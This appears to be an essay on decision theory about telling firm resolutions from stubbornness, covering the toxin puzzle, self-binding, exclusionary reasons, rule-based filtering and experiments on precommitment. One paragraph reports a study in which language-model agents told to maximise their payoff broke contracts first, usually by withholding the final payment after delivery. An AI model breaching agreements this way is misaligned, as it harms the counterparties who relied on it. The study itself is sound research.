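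Andreou applies the idea to cases where each lapse seems harmless. Suppose someone must save a little from most pay packets to retire comfortably. If enough of her future selves are going to save, she thinks, today's contribution makes no difference, and if too few will, it is wasted. So she spends the money, and reasons the same way at the next payday. Yet at every payday she would prefer always saving to never saving. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the parties are one person at different times. Each does what is best given its own concerns, and all end up worse off.

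She could look for a device that penalises spending. But Andreou points out that good devices can be hard to find, and that people may put off looking for one just as they put off saving. So someone who has arranged no device may still sincerely care about saving. Andreou also defends the view that a rational agent can be resolute. If Andreou is right, paying for a device may be "needlessly roundabout", and people might need devices only because they are irrationally irresolute.

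The defence covers only plans that bring benefits of cooperation or self-control which the agent can't get without restraint. The saver who won't touch this month's $50 may be rational, even if spending it would make no visible difference to her retirement. The defence doesn't cover someone who expects no such benefit and refuses to spend because she once said she wouldn't. Andreou also treats preferences as comparative evaluations that a person's choices needn't reveal. Someone may leave the money alone out of habit, or carry through an old plan without thinking, while still judging that spending it would be nicer.

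### The toxin puzzle

In *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, Mintoff (2022) quotes David Gauthier as holding that it can be rational to commit to an act even when one expects that, once the time comes, another act would make the rest of one's life go better. On Gauthier's view, one should then restrict later deliberation to fit the commitment. Mintoff calls this kind of view a Commitment account, on which an intention and a belief about how to carry it out together form a complete reason for acting, even without any desire or preference.

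The standard test for such views is a puzzle that the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A billionaire offers someone $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by morning, hours before she is due to drink, and she can keep it even if she doesn't drink. Kavka ruled out outside help, such as arranging a penalty for not drinking or hiring someone to force her, so she can only resolve to drink.

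If she would pay $1,000 to avoid a day's illness, the possible results are:

| | Drinks the toxin | Doesn't drink it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to drink at midnight | $999,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Didn't intend to drink at midnight | -$1,000 | $0 |

Kavka concluded that she probably can't win the money. By tomorrow afternoon the bank will either have paid her or not, so drinking can only cost her $1,000. She knows tonight that she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. He thought an intention needs reasons for the act itself, so people can't intend to do something just because having the intention would be useful, any more than they can believe something because someone pays them to. For Kavka, then, a bare refusal can only be as firm as the agent's reasons for refusing when the moment comes. An agent that expects to have none doesn't intend to refuse, however useful the intention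 might be.

Gauthier thought that she can form the intention and should then drink. He compared intending and drinking, which together are worth $999,000 to her, with doing neither, which gets her nothing. In the 1990s he developed this into a general test, under which it is rational to carry out a plan that was worth adopting as long as doing so still leaves the agent better off than never having adopted it. Since drinking passes the test, she has no reason tonight to expect that she will back out, and the scanner will detect a sincere intention.

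Bratman drew the line elsewhere, in a 1998 paper that compares the toxin with ordinary temptation. He asked how the agent would later feel about its choice. If the office worker goes into the bar, the next day he will wish he had gone home. If the woman pours the toxin away, she will have $1 million instead of $999,000 and nothing to regret. So the office worker should stick to his resolution, but the woman has no good reason to stick to hers. Because she can see this tonight, she can't rationally form it. Verbeek doesn't rely on regret in his account of the office worker, since the man can foresee his regret just as well when his friends call, so it gives him no reason to decide earlier.

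Many people can't believe that a rational person with $1 million already in the bank would make herself ill for no purpose, as Gauthier's view seems to require. But Bratman's test has an awkward result for the traveller in the desert. If he cares only about his own advantage, he won't regret keeping his $1,000 once he is safe in the city, so he can't sincerely intend to pay, and the driver leaves him behind. On Gauthier's test he pays, because being alive and $1,000 poorer is better than dying.

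The driver in Chicken gets little help from either philosopher. Suppose she resolves to go straight and the other car keeps coming. Keeping to her resolution now costs her 10, whereas without it she would have swerved and lost 1, so the plan fails Gauthier's test. Nor would she later regret having swerved. (Whether an agent should carry out a threat that has failed to deter is a harder question than this one case suggests.)

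Gauthier's step from a commitment worth making to an act worth doing also needs care for a more general reason. *Legality and rationality* (2013), a comment on Shapiro's theory of law, rejects a similar step for legal rules, arguing that it may be rational to commit to following a system's rules in all or most of the cases they cover, but not rational to follow one when it appears to require the wrong outcome. The argument relies on epistemic responsibility, roughly the idea that a rational agent must answer for the beliefs it acts on. This objection has little force against the saver, who has learned nothing new by payday, but is stronger against a driver who has just seen that her plan is about to kill her.

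### Agents who would bind themselves if they could

Other philosophers accept that a bare decision may fail to bind but deny that this counts against the standard theory. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines such a defence by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. In one of their cases, Satan's Apple, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, and so on) and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. She values each piece at the fraction of the apple it contains. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden, and she values expulsion at −10.

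Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, taking the first one can't change whether she takes finitely or infinitely many, so she gains a half by taking it. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so under the standard theory she should accept each offer. She eats the whole apple, gains 1, loses 10, and ends up at -9, when she could have had 0 by refusing everything. If she could bind herself at the start to take the first hundred pieces and no more, she would have nearly all of the apple and stay in Eden.

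Arntzenius and his co-authors conclude that the trouble lies in Eve's situation, not her reasoning. In their view, some situations "exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". Meacham generalizes this as the Binding Principle: if a theory of choice has counterintuitive results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. The principle allows a theorist to set such agents aside, but it doesn't imply that all rational agents can bind themselves.

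Meacham describes a man in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo, an hour's walk from each, with five hours left before nightfall. Death has made a very reliable prediction of which city the man will go to, and is waiting for him there. As the man walks towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so he turns round, and the same thing happens on the way to Damascus. If he follows causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they are likely to bring about, he spends four extra hours wandering back and forth, even though he could have predicted this at the start. He could avoid this by picking either city and walking straight there. If the Binding Principle were sound, this would be no objection to causal decision theory, because a man who could bind himself to one city would do so.

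Meacham argues against the principle on the ground that an agent who can bind itself faces a different decision problem, with more options. The claim that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself is therefore a claim about some other situation. Omniscience would help her too, but nobody thinks that a theory of choice may ignore its bad results for people who aren't omniscient. The excuse would be fair if no theory could help an agent who can't bind itself, but some can. Meacham constructs a theory on which an agent should do whatever it would have wanted, at the outset, to bind itself to do. Eve could follow it by stopping after a hundred pieces, without binding herself or needing special willpower. He admits that it has strange results too. On this theory, an alcoholic should go to a bar for the atmosphere because going and not drinking is the best plan, even though she expects to drink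 once she is there.

His criticism seems right as far as it goes. The fact that an agent would have been wise to bind itself is no evidence that it could, or that it did. Suppose Eve says on the hundred-and-first offer that she will take no more apple. If she has bound herself, she can't take the next piece. If she hasn't, she should still take it according to the standard theory, and anyone who thinks her refusal rational needs another theory, such as resolute choice, to defend it.

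### When the other side can see the plan

In the cases of temptation, a resolution only has to work on the person who makes it. With two parties, it can also affect whether there is a deal at all, which gives a different argument for keeping to it. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, a study of how AI agents negotiate and carry out contracts, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) consider a case where one party decides whether to accept a contract, and accepting commits it to performing its side. The second party, which is resolute, then either complies or exploits the first. They prove that the resolute party will comply if both parties prefer mutual compliance to no deal, exploitation would leave the first party worse off than no deal, and the first party knows the resolute party's plan before accepting.

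Suppose a supplier can make some goods for $30. They are worth $80 to a customer, who agrees to pay $50 after delivery. If both keep the agreement, the customer gains $30 and the supplier gains $20. If the customer takes the goods and pays nothing, he gains $80 and the supplier loses $30. So once the goods arrive, he is $50 better off not paying. But if the supplier can see beforehand that he plans not to pay, she won't sign, and he gets nothing. He therefore does best to adopt the plan of paying, and because he is resolute, he carries it out. The case of the traveller in the desert and the face-reading driver has the same structure, except that a life is at stake instead of $30.

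The result fails for smaller kinds of cheating, as Sajja and Zimmermann acknowledge. Let the customer plan to hold back an amount $w$ of the price. His gain is then $30 + w$ and the supplier's is $20 - w$. She still does better by signing than by walking away as long as

$$20 - w > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad w < 20$$

If the customer plans to hold back $15, the supplier can foresee it and will still sign if her only alternative is no deal, leaving him with $45 instead of $30. A resolute customer who looks only at his own gain will therefore plan to cheat her by a little less than $20, and will carry out that plan as firmly as he would an honest one. When such a customer says "I won't break this contract", his resoluteness gives the supplier reason to expect full payment only if planning a partial breach would lose him the deal.

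The supplier might also cheat, and a customer who always performs would encourage this. Sajja and Zimmermann show that a resolute party can do better by planning to comply only as long as the other side does, if withdrawing its own performance would hurt a cheat enough. This deters an early breach better than a late one, because near the end there is little left to withhold. If each side can see the other's plan at signing, planning a large late breach is still self-defeating, because the other side would refuse to sign. Neither safeguard is sure to prevent a small late breach, so Sajja and Zimmermann think that repeated dealings or outside enforcement may still be necessary.

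Sajja and Zimmermann had three language models carry out 180 ready-made catering contracts, with instructions to maximise their own payoff. Paired with a supplier that performed as long as the customer did, GPT-5.6 Sol in the customer's role broke the contract first in 90% of games, typically by withholding the last payment after all the food had arrived. Its average payoff was 366.1, against 343.8 for a programmed customer that kept to the contract as long as the supplier did. The games don't test the theorem, though. A model had nothing to gain by having resolved to pay, because the contract was already in force when play began and the supplier couldn't see the customer's plan. When the models were told not to break a contract first, or that they would deal with the same party again, they breached much less often, though often with a substantially lower payoff.

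## Telling a firm resolution from stubbornness

Suppose a resolution can bind without outside help, at least against temptation. A resolute person and a merely stubborn one then refuse the same thing, perhaps with the same effort, but they differ in what would make them reconsider.

In January, a doctor tells two women, Clara and Ruth, that their blood tests show strain on the liver, and each resolves to drink no wine until April. In February, a friend at a party offers Clara a glass of her favourite wine, and she thinks one glass can't do any harm. Ruth learns from the clinic that the laboratory swapped her sample with someone else's and that her liver is fine. If both go on refusing wine simply because they resolved to, most people would call Clara firm and Ruth stubborn.

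### Habits of not reconsidering

In his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Bratman argues that people seldom decide whether to reconsider a plan. They carry on until something makes them think again, and habit mostly determines what makes them do so. He holds that not reconsidering on a particular occasion is reasonable if it comes from a reasonable habit, and that a habit is reasonable if it serves the person's aims in the long run. Verbeek, summarizing the theory, writes that new information may give people grounds to reopen a settled plan.

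Clara benefits from a habit of not reconsidering medical resolutions at parties, where she is likely to judge them badly, but nobody would benefit from a habit of ignoring the clinic's corrections. These verdicts don't depend on how things turn out. If the glass would have been harmless, Clara has missed a pleasure but hasn't been irrational. Ruth was wrong to ignore the correction even if the clinic rings again in March to say that the first result was right after all.

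It is less clear how to describe the habit. Suppose the friend with the glass is a liver specialist who has just read Clara's results. If Clara ignores this friend, she is following both a habit that is good on the whole, ignoring what people say about wine at parties, and a bad one, ignoring specialists who have read her results. So we also have to look at her particular reason for reconsidering.

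In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Richard Holton defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in the face of the desires it was supposed to defeat. Strength of will is reasonably keeping the resolution despite those desires, and keeping it unreasonably is stubbornness. He imagines resolving to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and being desperately thirsty after one. The resolution was supposed to defeat exactly this desire, but holding out would be stubborn because the reason for the resolution was trivial.

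Holton also distinguishes revising a resolution, which means changing it, from reconsidering it and rehearsing it. Reconsidering it means suspending it while thinking the question through again, which under temptation is like "removing the bolts on a sluice" just to feel the force of the water. Rehearsing it means reminding oneself of it, and perhaps of one's reasons, while it stays in force. A smoker who wants to quit can't avoid all thought of cigarettes, because she has to notice when she is reaching for one, but she may be able to avoid going through the steps of reopening the question. Similarly, almost anyone can obey an instruction not to work out a long multiplication, even though nobody can obey one not to think of the number two.

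Holton finds support in the psychologist Walter Mischel's experiments, in which children could have one cookie at once or two if they waited. Children who could see the cookies were far worse at waiting. Those who managed to wait sang, covered their eyes or played with their hands and feet, and now and then reminded themselves what they were waiting for. Holton thinks that seeing the cookies provoked the children to reconsider. That fits the results, but so does the simpler explanation that seeing the cookies made the children want them more.

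On Holton's account, a resolution gives Clara a strong reason not to reconsider when the prompt comes from a desire that she made the resolution to defeat. His examples suggest four grounds for reopening one:

- The reason for it was trivial, and the desire against it is especially strong, and justifiably so.
- Circumstances have changed, and keeping it would no longer serve its purpose.
- It rested on a premise that turns out to be false.
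- Something far more important comes up, or it becomes clear that going through with it would be wrong. (Holton says this about agreements with other people.)

None of these applies to Clara, whereas Ruth has just learned that her resolution rested on a false premise.

Suppose that Clara, with the glass in front of her, remembers an article claiming that such blood tests are often wrong. Holton says that someone who gives up a resolution because they are convinced its premise was false doesn't show weakness of will, even if the conviction is unreasonable, unless it is a rationalisation triggered by the desire itself. Clara may not be able to tell whether hers is a rationalisation. But she can ask her doctor about the article on Monday, when it will be just as good a reason to doubt the test and there will be no wine in front of her. If she has lost interest in the article by then, the wine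 probably made it seem convincing. Waiting means missing only one glass, but the driver in Chicken doesn't have time to wait.

### Whether refusing to reconsider is rational

The bootstrapping worry about plans also applies to resolutions. Holton describes a young, healthy smoker who ought to give up soon, though no single cigarette will do her much harm. She has no reason to forgo this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop next week, but apparently she does if she has resolved to stop today. Holton answers that her resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider, which need not be a decisive reason not to smoke once she has reconsidered. He compares refusing to reconsider to avoiding long division among a people whose god punishes every correct answer. Avoiding long division is merely inconvenient, whereas training themselves to get the answers wrong would be irrational.

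A drawback of this defence is that once Clara starts to reconsider, her resolution is only one consideration among many. A guest who demands that she justify her refusal on the spot may therefore do as much damage as the friend with the glass. Holton applies the same distinction to Kavka's toxin puzzle. He thinks a woman who reconsiders drinking the toxin after the money has arrived should change her mind. It is harder to say whether she should reconsider, because her intention has served its purpose, but the desire to avoid being ill is the one she had to overcome.

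In a 2009 book, Holton described a resolution as a pair of intentions, one to do something and another not to let the first be deflected. Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, argues that temptation weakens both. When Clara has resolved not to drink, temptation makes her feel she has a reason to drink. She can't rationally drink while she still intends not to, so she will seem to have an equally strong reason to drop that intention and the one protecting it. Liberman proposes replacing the second intention with a desire. *Resolution and Resolve*, a 2023 article, objects that neither the second intention nor the desire would hold, because temptation makes the reasons for giving in stand out so strongly. If these critics are right, people who keep resolutions need some other help, perhaps distraction of the kind Mischel's children used, so looking away from a temptation is not a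 sign of stubbornness.

Clara might also be able to look at the question and still keep her resolution. *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021) treats a case like hers as a disagreement with her own past judgement, which raises the question of which judgement deserves more trust. In January Clara had her doctor's advice and no glass in front of her, so her judgement then was better. Ruth now knows everything she knew in January, and also that the laboratory made a mistake, so she should trust her judgement today. The philosopher Brian Hedden, whom Liberman quotes, reaches a similar conclusion from a person's evidence about herself. Someone who usually forms sensible intentions, and usually reconsiders them because of temptation, should not reconsider them unless she has strong evidence that this case is different.

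### Refusals that look alike

Clara and Ruth both thought about wine before they gave it up. An observer who sees only a refusal can't assume that the person thought about the option first. Suppose four officials each receive a building application with an envelope of cash inside, and each returns the application with the envelope still in it.

| Official | What happened | If the envelope held ten times as much |
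|---|---|---|
| Adams | weighed the money against the risk of dismissal and decided against it | he might take it |
| Baker | has a rule of accepting nothing from applicants | she would still return it |
| Cole | never noticed the envelope | he would still return it, unless he noticed it |
| Dunn | decided to take the money and couldn't bring herself to do it | she probably still couldn't |

Only Adams weighed the option and rejected it on its merits. *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, gives the standard account of what Baker does. Raz defines an exclusionary reason as a reason not to act on certain other reasons. In his example, Ann hears late one evening of a complicated investment that she must accept or decline by midnight. She declines because she is too tired to trust her own judgement, not because she has found the investment to be a bad one.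 She takes her tiredness as a reason not to act on whatever she might conclude about the investment's merits.

Exclusionary reasons can be limited in scope. Baker's rule excludes the amount of money, but it needn't exclude the fact that the building is about to collapse. Raz also made clear in later work that such reasons rule out acting on a consideration, but not thinking about it. Baker can wonder how much is in the envelope, provided that it doesn't affect what she does. Raz's account therefore explains how someone can reasonably refuse an option without weighing it. It doesn't show that she should also keep the option out of her mind, which takes a further argument, such as Holton's claim that thinking about it will make her give in.

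Dunn is closer to a case from Harry Frankfurt's essay *On the Necessity of Ideals*. A mother concludes, after careful thought, that it would be best to give up her child for adoption. When the moment comes, she finds she can't, though she still thinks it would be best. Frankfurt calls an act unthinkable for someone if she can't bring herself to will it and endorses her own aversion to it. Her endorsement distinguishes the mother from someone with a phobia, who may wish to be rid of the fear that stops him.

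In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), Bernard Williams described people who will not consider certain acts at all, because they think it dishonourable or absurd to treat them as alternatives. In a later essay, he wrote of a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of them his wife. If the man stops to work out whether morality permits him to save her, he has had "one thought too many". Holton borrows the phrase for someone who has made an agreement, received the benefit, and then considers whether to do her part.

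Frankfurt's mother thinks the act through and can't do it, while Williams's people never start thinking about it. Neither is stubborn just for that, since neither is clinging to an earlier decision. But people have also found it unthinkable to share a meal with someone of a lower caste, so the fact that a person finds an act unthinkable doesn't show that the refusal is a good one. (Whether the act is still an option for her is a separate question.)

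### Filtering first and maximising afterwards

Decision theorists can model Baker and Cole with the same formula. Let $A$ be the set of options, and let $F(A)$ be those that remain after some filter has removed the others. The agent then picks the best of what is left, where $EU$ is expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in F(A)} EU(a)$$

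$F$ is a rule for Baker, but for Cole it is whatever he happened to notice. In cases like Cole's, economists call $F(A)$ the consideration set. If a shopper buys tea when coffee is also on the shelf, she may prefer tea, or she may not have seen the coffee. Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay showed in *Revealed Attention* (2012) that an observer can sometimes tell which is true. They assumed that removing something a shopper hasn't noticed doesn't change what else she notices. So if she stops buying tea when the shop removes the coffee, she must have noticed the coffee earlier and preferred the tea.

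In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) proposes a rule-based filter for moral absolutists, who believe that no amount of benefit can justify violating certain duties. If their view were represented by giving every killing an infinitely negative value, any act with the slightest chance of killing someone would be infinitely bad, and driving a safe car would be no better than driving a dangerous one. Under Barrington's alternative, Filtered Maximization, the agent first works out each act's expected duty value, which measures how badly the act might violate a duty, and discards every act whose duty value falls below a threshold. The agent then picks the remaining act with the highest overall expected value.

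In Barrington's example, Gary has a duty not to kill and must decide how to get to work. Each killing has a duty value of -10 million, and the threshold is -1,000. Gary must therefore discard any act with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing one person, or more than a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing two. The risk for the unsafe car in the table is illustrative.

| Option | Risk | Expected duty value | Passes the filter |
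|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe car | 1 in 1,000 of killing one person | -10,000 | no |
| Car wired to the world's nuclear weapons | 1 in 1 million of killing 8 billion | -80 billion | no |
| Safe car | 1 in 1 million of killing one person | -10 | yes |
| Self-driving car | 1 in 10 billion of killing one person | -0.001 | yes |
| Staying at home | about zero | about 0 | yes |

If getting to work is worth 50 to Gary, the safe car is worth 40, the self-driving car 49.999 and staying at home 0. He therefore takes the self-driving car. (Barrington's own figures for the nuclear and self-driving cars are each off by a factor of ten.)

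The filter rules out driving the unsafe car because of the risk, no matter what Gary would gain. He won't consider driving it even if his employer offers him a million dollars to come in, but he can consider it again if a mechanic replaces the brakes and cuts the risk to 1 in a million. So a refusal can hold against any reward without being stubborn. If Gary still won't consider the car after the repair, the filter doesn't explain his refusal. Barrington also uses "stubborn" in a narrower, formal sense, for an agent who prefers a sure thing to any gamble on something better, however good the odds. Gary isn't stubborn in that sense either, since he accepts small risks.

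Filtering has odd results, some of which Barrington accepts. If every act falls below the threshold, Gary has nothing left to choose from, and Barrington leaves open what he should do. A filter can also be easy to get around. Suppose that a killing has a duty value of -100, the threshold is -5, and someone is pointing a gun with 99 of its 100 chambers loaded. Pulling the trigger has an expected duty value of -99, so it is forbidden. But if she tosses five coins and pulls the trigger only if they all land heads, the chance of a killing drops to about 3.1%, the expected duty value is about -3.1, and the plan passes the filter. If enough lives depended on her firing, she would have to toss the coins. Barrington finds this hard to justify. It is a reason to check whether an agent that refuses an act outright would accept a plan with a smaller chance of the same harm.

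### Whether to look before refusing

Baker returns the envelope without opening it, and Clara won't reopen her question at the party. The statistician I. J. Good gave a general argument against such refusals to look in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). He considered an agent that always maximises expected utility and revises its probabilities correctly when it learns something. If information costs nothing, such an agent never expects to do worse by getting it before choosing. Where $e$ stands for each thing it might learn,

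$$\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a EU(a \mid e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e P(e)\,EU(a \mid e)$$

An agent that looks before choosing expects to do at least as well as it would by choosing now, because after looking it can still choose whatever it would have chosen without looking.

In Chicken, suppose driver A thinks there is a 20% chance that B will go straight. Without looking, A expects -0.2 from swerving and $1 - 11 \times 0.2 = -1.2$ from going straight, so A swerves. Now suppose A can look to see whether B still has a steering wheel, that B will swerve if and only if B has one, and that looking doesn't affect what B does. With probability 0.8, A sees a wheel, goes straight and gets 1. With probability 0.2, A sees no wheel, swerves and gets -1. A's expected payoff is then $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, which is 0.8 more than without looking.

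The theorem doesn't apply if looking has a downside. If the glance takes A's eyes off the road and the expected loss from that is more than 0.8, A shouldn't look. Deciding whether to look also takes time, which is one reason people need habits like Bratman's. Looking can also do harm if others see it and react, since a refusal to look may be a signal to them.

Nor does the theorem cover agents that expect to choose badly once they have looked. Take the office worker with an unread message from his friends. Judged from his desk, going home is worth 6 and an ordinary evening at the bar is worth 2. There is a 10% chance that the message is about an old friend who is in town for one night, which would make the bar worth 12. If he reads it and then chooses well, he can expect $0.1 \times 12 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.6$, which is better than going straight home. But suppose that after reading an ordinary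 invitation he would give in with probability $q$. His expectation is then

$$0.1 \times 12 + 0.9 \times (6 - 4q) = 6.6 - 3.6q$$

This is above 6 only if $q$ is less than one in six. If he has an even chance of giving in, reading the message leaves him with 4.8, so he should not read it.

He could also ask his wife to read the message and tell him only if the old friend is in town, which would give him the useful information without the temptation. If he rejects this option too, even though it has no downside for him, his fear of giving in can't explain why. Similarly, if Ruth won't take the clinic's call because she is afraid of talking herself into a drink, she should be glad to let her doctor deal with it.

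Good's theorem can also fail for agents that filter. Barrington describes an agent holding a gun with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, pointed at a woman called Amber. If the loaded chamber is in line, pulling the trigger kills her, while not pulling it lets many other people die, though the agent will not have killed them. If an empty chamber is in line, pulling the trigger only frightens Amber, and not pulling it does nothing. Let Amber's death count as -100, the other deaths as -1,000 and the fright as -1, with the threshold at -5 as before. Pulling the trigger passes the filter because a 1% chance of killing her has a duty value of only -1. Its overall value is $-1 - 0.99 = -1.99$, against -10 for not pulling, so the agent pulls the trigger.

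Now suppose the agent can check the chamber first. If it is loaded, pulling the trigger would certainly kill Amber and is forbidden, so the others die. If it is empty, there is no reason to frighten her. Either way, the agent doesn't pull the trigger, and its expected value is -10. Checking carries no penalty of its own but lowers the agent's expected value by 8.01, so by its own calculation it should refuse to look. Barrington sees reasonably strong arguments both for and against counting this as a problem for absolutism. The case does show that people with strict rules can have a motive to stay ignorant, so that a forbidden act remains a permitted risk. In *Morality Under Risk*, Lee-Stronach (2018) reports and disputes a related argument by the philosopher Holly Smith that deontologists (who believe in moral constraints on pursuing good results) have no duty, by their own principles, to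 gather more information before they act.

### The vegan and the calculator

The essay *Precommitments* gives an everyday example of the choice between a rule and a fresh calculation. Mary and Jane both like the taste of meat, and both object to eating it only because doing so pays for factory farming. Jane eats no animal products, while Mary judges each dish separately. At a restaurant, Mary would need to know who supplies the meat, how they treat the animals, and how far her order will affect what the restaurant buys. The waiter probably can't tell her, so she orders mushrooms. Then her friend offers her the rest of his steak, and she has to work out whether accepting would lead him to order more meat in future.

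If Mary were the agent in Good's theorem, she would do at least as well as Jane, because she could follow Jane's rule whenever it gave the best result. The essay's case for Jane is that Mary isn't that agent. Her information takes effort to get and often comes from people with an interest in misleading her. She also decides whether to make an exception for herself while looking at something she wants to eat, and each exception makes the next one easier. This seems plausible, but the essay offers no evidence of how often people like Mary go wrong. Someone with good information and little taste for meat might do better by calculating than by following Jane's rule.

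A reader of the essay objected that it uses "precommitment" too loosely. The objection is right by Elster's test, because Jane has adopted a rule and nothing outside her stops her from eating the steak.

She isn't being stubborn if she refuses the leftover steak, because she adopted her rule to avoid having to judge such cases at the table. Eating leftovers that would otherwise be thrown away may well be harmless by her own values, but that gives her no reason to reopen the rule. Now suppose someone offers her meat grown from cells in a laboratory, and she can easily confirm that no factory farm profits from it. The danger the rule guards against is absent, and she can see this without trusting her judgement at the table. If she won't consider it even at home the next morning, and has no other reason for avoiding meat, she is being stubborn.

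### Questions to ask about a refusal

One test is to ask what the refusal was for. Clara can answer that she wanted to protect her liver, and Jane that she didn't want to pay for factory farming. Someone who can say only that she has always refused hasn't yet shown that she is keeping a resolution. She may have a habit, or may find the act unthinkable.

One way to tell a firm resolution from stubbornness is to ask what would reopen the question. The answer should fit the resolution's purpose. A new blood test should matter to Clara, but the quality of the wine shouldn't. Jane should care where the meat comes from. A refusal that nothing would reopen may still be a good one, as with some of the acts Williams had in mind, but its defender has to show that no foreseeable fact could bear on its purpose.

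One test is whether the person decided beforehand when the resolution would stop applying. At the party Clara has a motive to invent exceptions, and after the clinic's call Ruth may invent new reasons to carry on because she doesn't want to have gone without wine for nothing. Conditions set in January would be free of both pressures. Few people write such conditions down, so anyone judging the case will often have to work out what the person would have said in January if asked. The answer will be uncertain, but her stated purpose and her conduct in similar cases are evidence.

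A driver who announces "I will not swerve" can easily explain that she wants the other driver to give way. It would also be sensible for her to reconsider if the other car plainly wasn't going to turn. But if she decided this beforehand and the other driver knows it, he can make her reconsider just by going straight.

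## Testing whether people bind themselves or only resist

Someone asked to justify a refusal can make up an answer, or sincerely give the wrong one, so economists have looked at what people choose before temptation arrives. Extra options normally do no harm, because nobody has to take them. But an agent that wants to be bound will choose a smaller set of options over a larger set that contains it, and may pay to do so. *Restricting Temptations* (Crockett, Braams and colleagues, 2013) cites a finding that people buy cigarettes and junk food in small quantities although buying in bulk would save them money. Shoppers who are short of cash or cupboard space might do the same, so researchers have tried to separate the wish to be bound from other motives.

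### What it is worth to have an option removed

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe an agent that first chooses a set of options $A$ and later picks something from it. The agent values the set at

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

Here $u(x)$ is what option $x$ is worth when it is the only one available, and $v(x)$ is how strongly it tempts the agent at the moment of choice. The agent picks the option with the highest $u+v$. If another option is more tempting, resisting it lowers the agent's utility by the difference between the two values of $v$.

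Suppose that for the office worker $u(\text{home})=6$, $u(\text{bar})=2$, $v(\text{home})=0$ and $v(\text{bar})=3$. With both options open, home scores 6 and the bar scores $2+3=5$, so he goes home. But he has to resist a pull of 3 on the way, which leaves the evening worth only $6-3=3$. If home were his only option, the evening would be worth 6, and if the bar were, it would be worth $5-3=2$. At his desk he would therefore pay up to 3 to have the bar removed, even though he will walk past it anyway. Changing the pull of the bar gives these results:

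| Pull of the bar | Where he goes | Value of having both options | Most he would pay to remove the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | home | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | home | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | home | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | bar | 2 | 4 |

Paying to remove an option doesn't show that someone would have taken it. In Strotz's theory, a sophisticated chooser who expects to resist the option has no reason to pay, because only giving in would harm him. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, he may still pay to avoid the effort of resisting.

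In *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices* (2018), Séverine Toussaert looked for people who want a temptation removed even though they expect to resist it. Her participants did a tedious task, with the temptation to read a story during it. She asked whether they wanted access to the story, then randomly gave access to some who had asked to do without it. By their stated preferences, between a quarter and a third of participants were the kind of people she was looking for, and nearly all of those who then had access to the story resisted reading it.

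The formula depends on an assumption called set betweenness. If an agent likes set $A$ at least as much as set $B$, then it likes the two combined no more than $A$ and no less than $B$. Only the most tempting option matters, so the assumption excludes a man who can walk past either a bar or a casino but finds it harder to pass both in one evening. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that temptations might add up like this, and Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that the assumption excludes plausible and interesting kinds of temptation. The assumption also excludes people who want more options because they don't yet know which one will turn out best.

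### Pigeons that give up an option

Pigeons can prefer to have fewer options. In *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, Rachlin and Green (1972) let pigeons choose between two seconds' access to grain immediately and four seconds' access after a four-second delay. The birds always took the smaller, immediate reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two alternatives. After $T$ seconds, one led to the same choice between the two rewards, and the other led to only the large delayed reward. The birds kept both rewards available and then took the small one when $T$ was small, but chose the alternative with only the large reward when $T$ was large.

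A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose a pigeon values a reward at its size divided by one plus the delay in seconds. With the grain in front of it, the small reward is worth 2 and the large one $4/5=0.8$. Ten seconds earlier, they are worth $2/11 \approx 0.18$ and $4/15 \approx 0.27$, so the bird's preference is reversed. With these illustrative numbers, the bird prefers the large reward whenever $T$ is more than three seconds. Strotz showed that a constant discount rate would rule out this reversal.

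It is less clear that the birds meant to bind themselves. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) point out in *Don't Let Me Do That!* that an animal could learn such behaviour from rewards without consciously expecting to change its mind. In their model, many simple learners work in parallel, each discounting at its own constant rate, and their average comes close to the kind of curve used for the pigeons. The combined system can precommit, though no part of it is planning against another. Kurth-Nelson and Redish say that nobody yet knows how far precommitment depends on insight into one's own future impulses. A preference for the smaller set therefore doesn't establish that the birds had the purpose Elster's first condition requires.

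In a follow-up experiment, *Commitment using punishment* (1996), the pigeons could still take the small reward after committing themselves, but they were punished if they did. They occasionally took it anyway, as the office worker did when his forfeit was too small.

### Savers who lock up their money

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested whether people would restrict access to their own savings. They surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of a bank in the Philippines and, a month later, offered a new account to 710 of them, chosen at random. Clients who opened it couldn't withdraw their money until they reached a goal they had set. The account had no other advantage over an ordinary one, yet 202 clients (28.4%) opened it. After a year, bank savings in the group offered the account had risen by about 80% relative to the control group.

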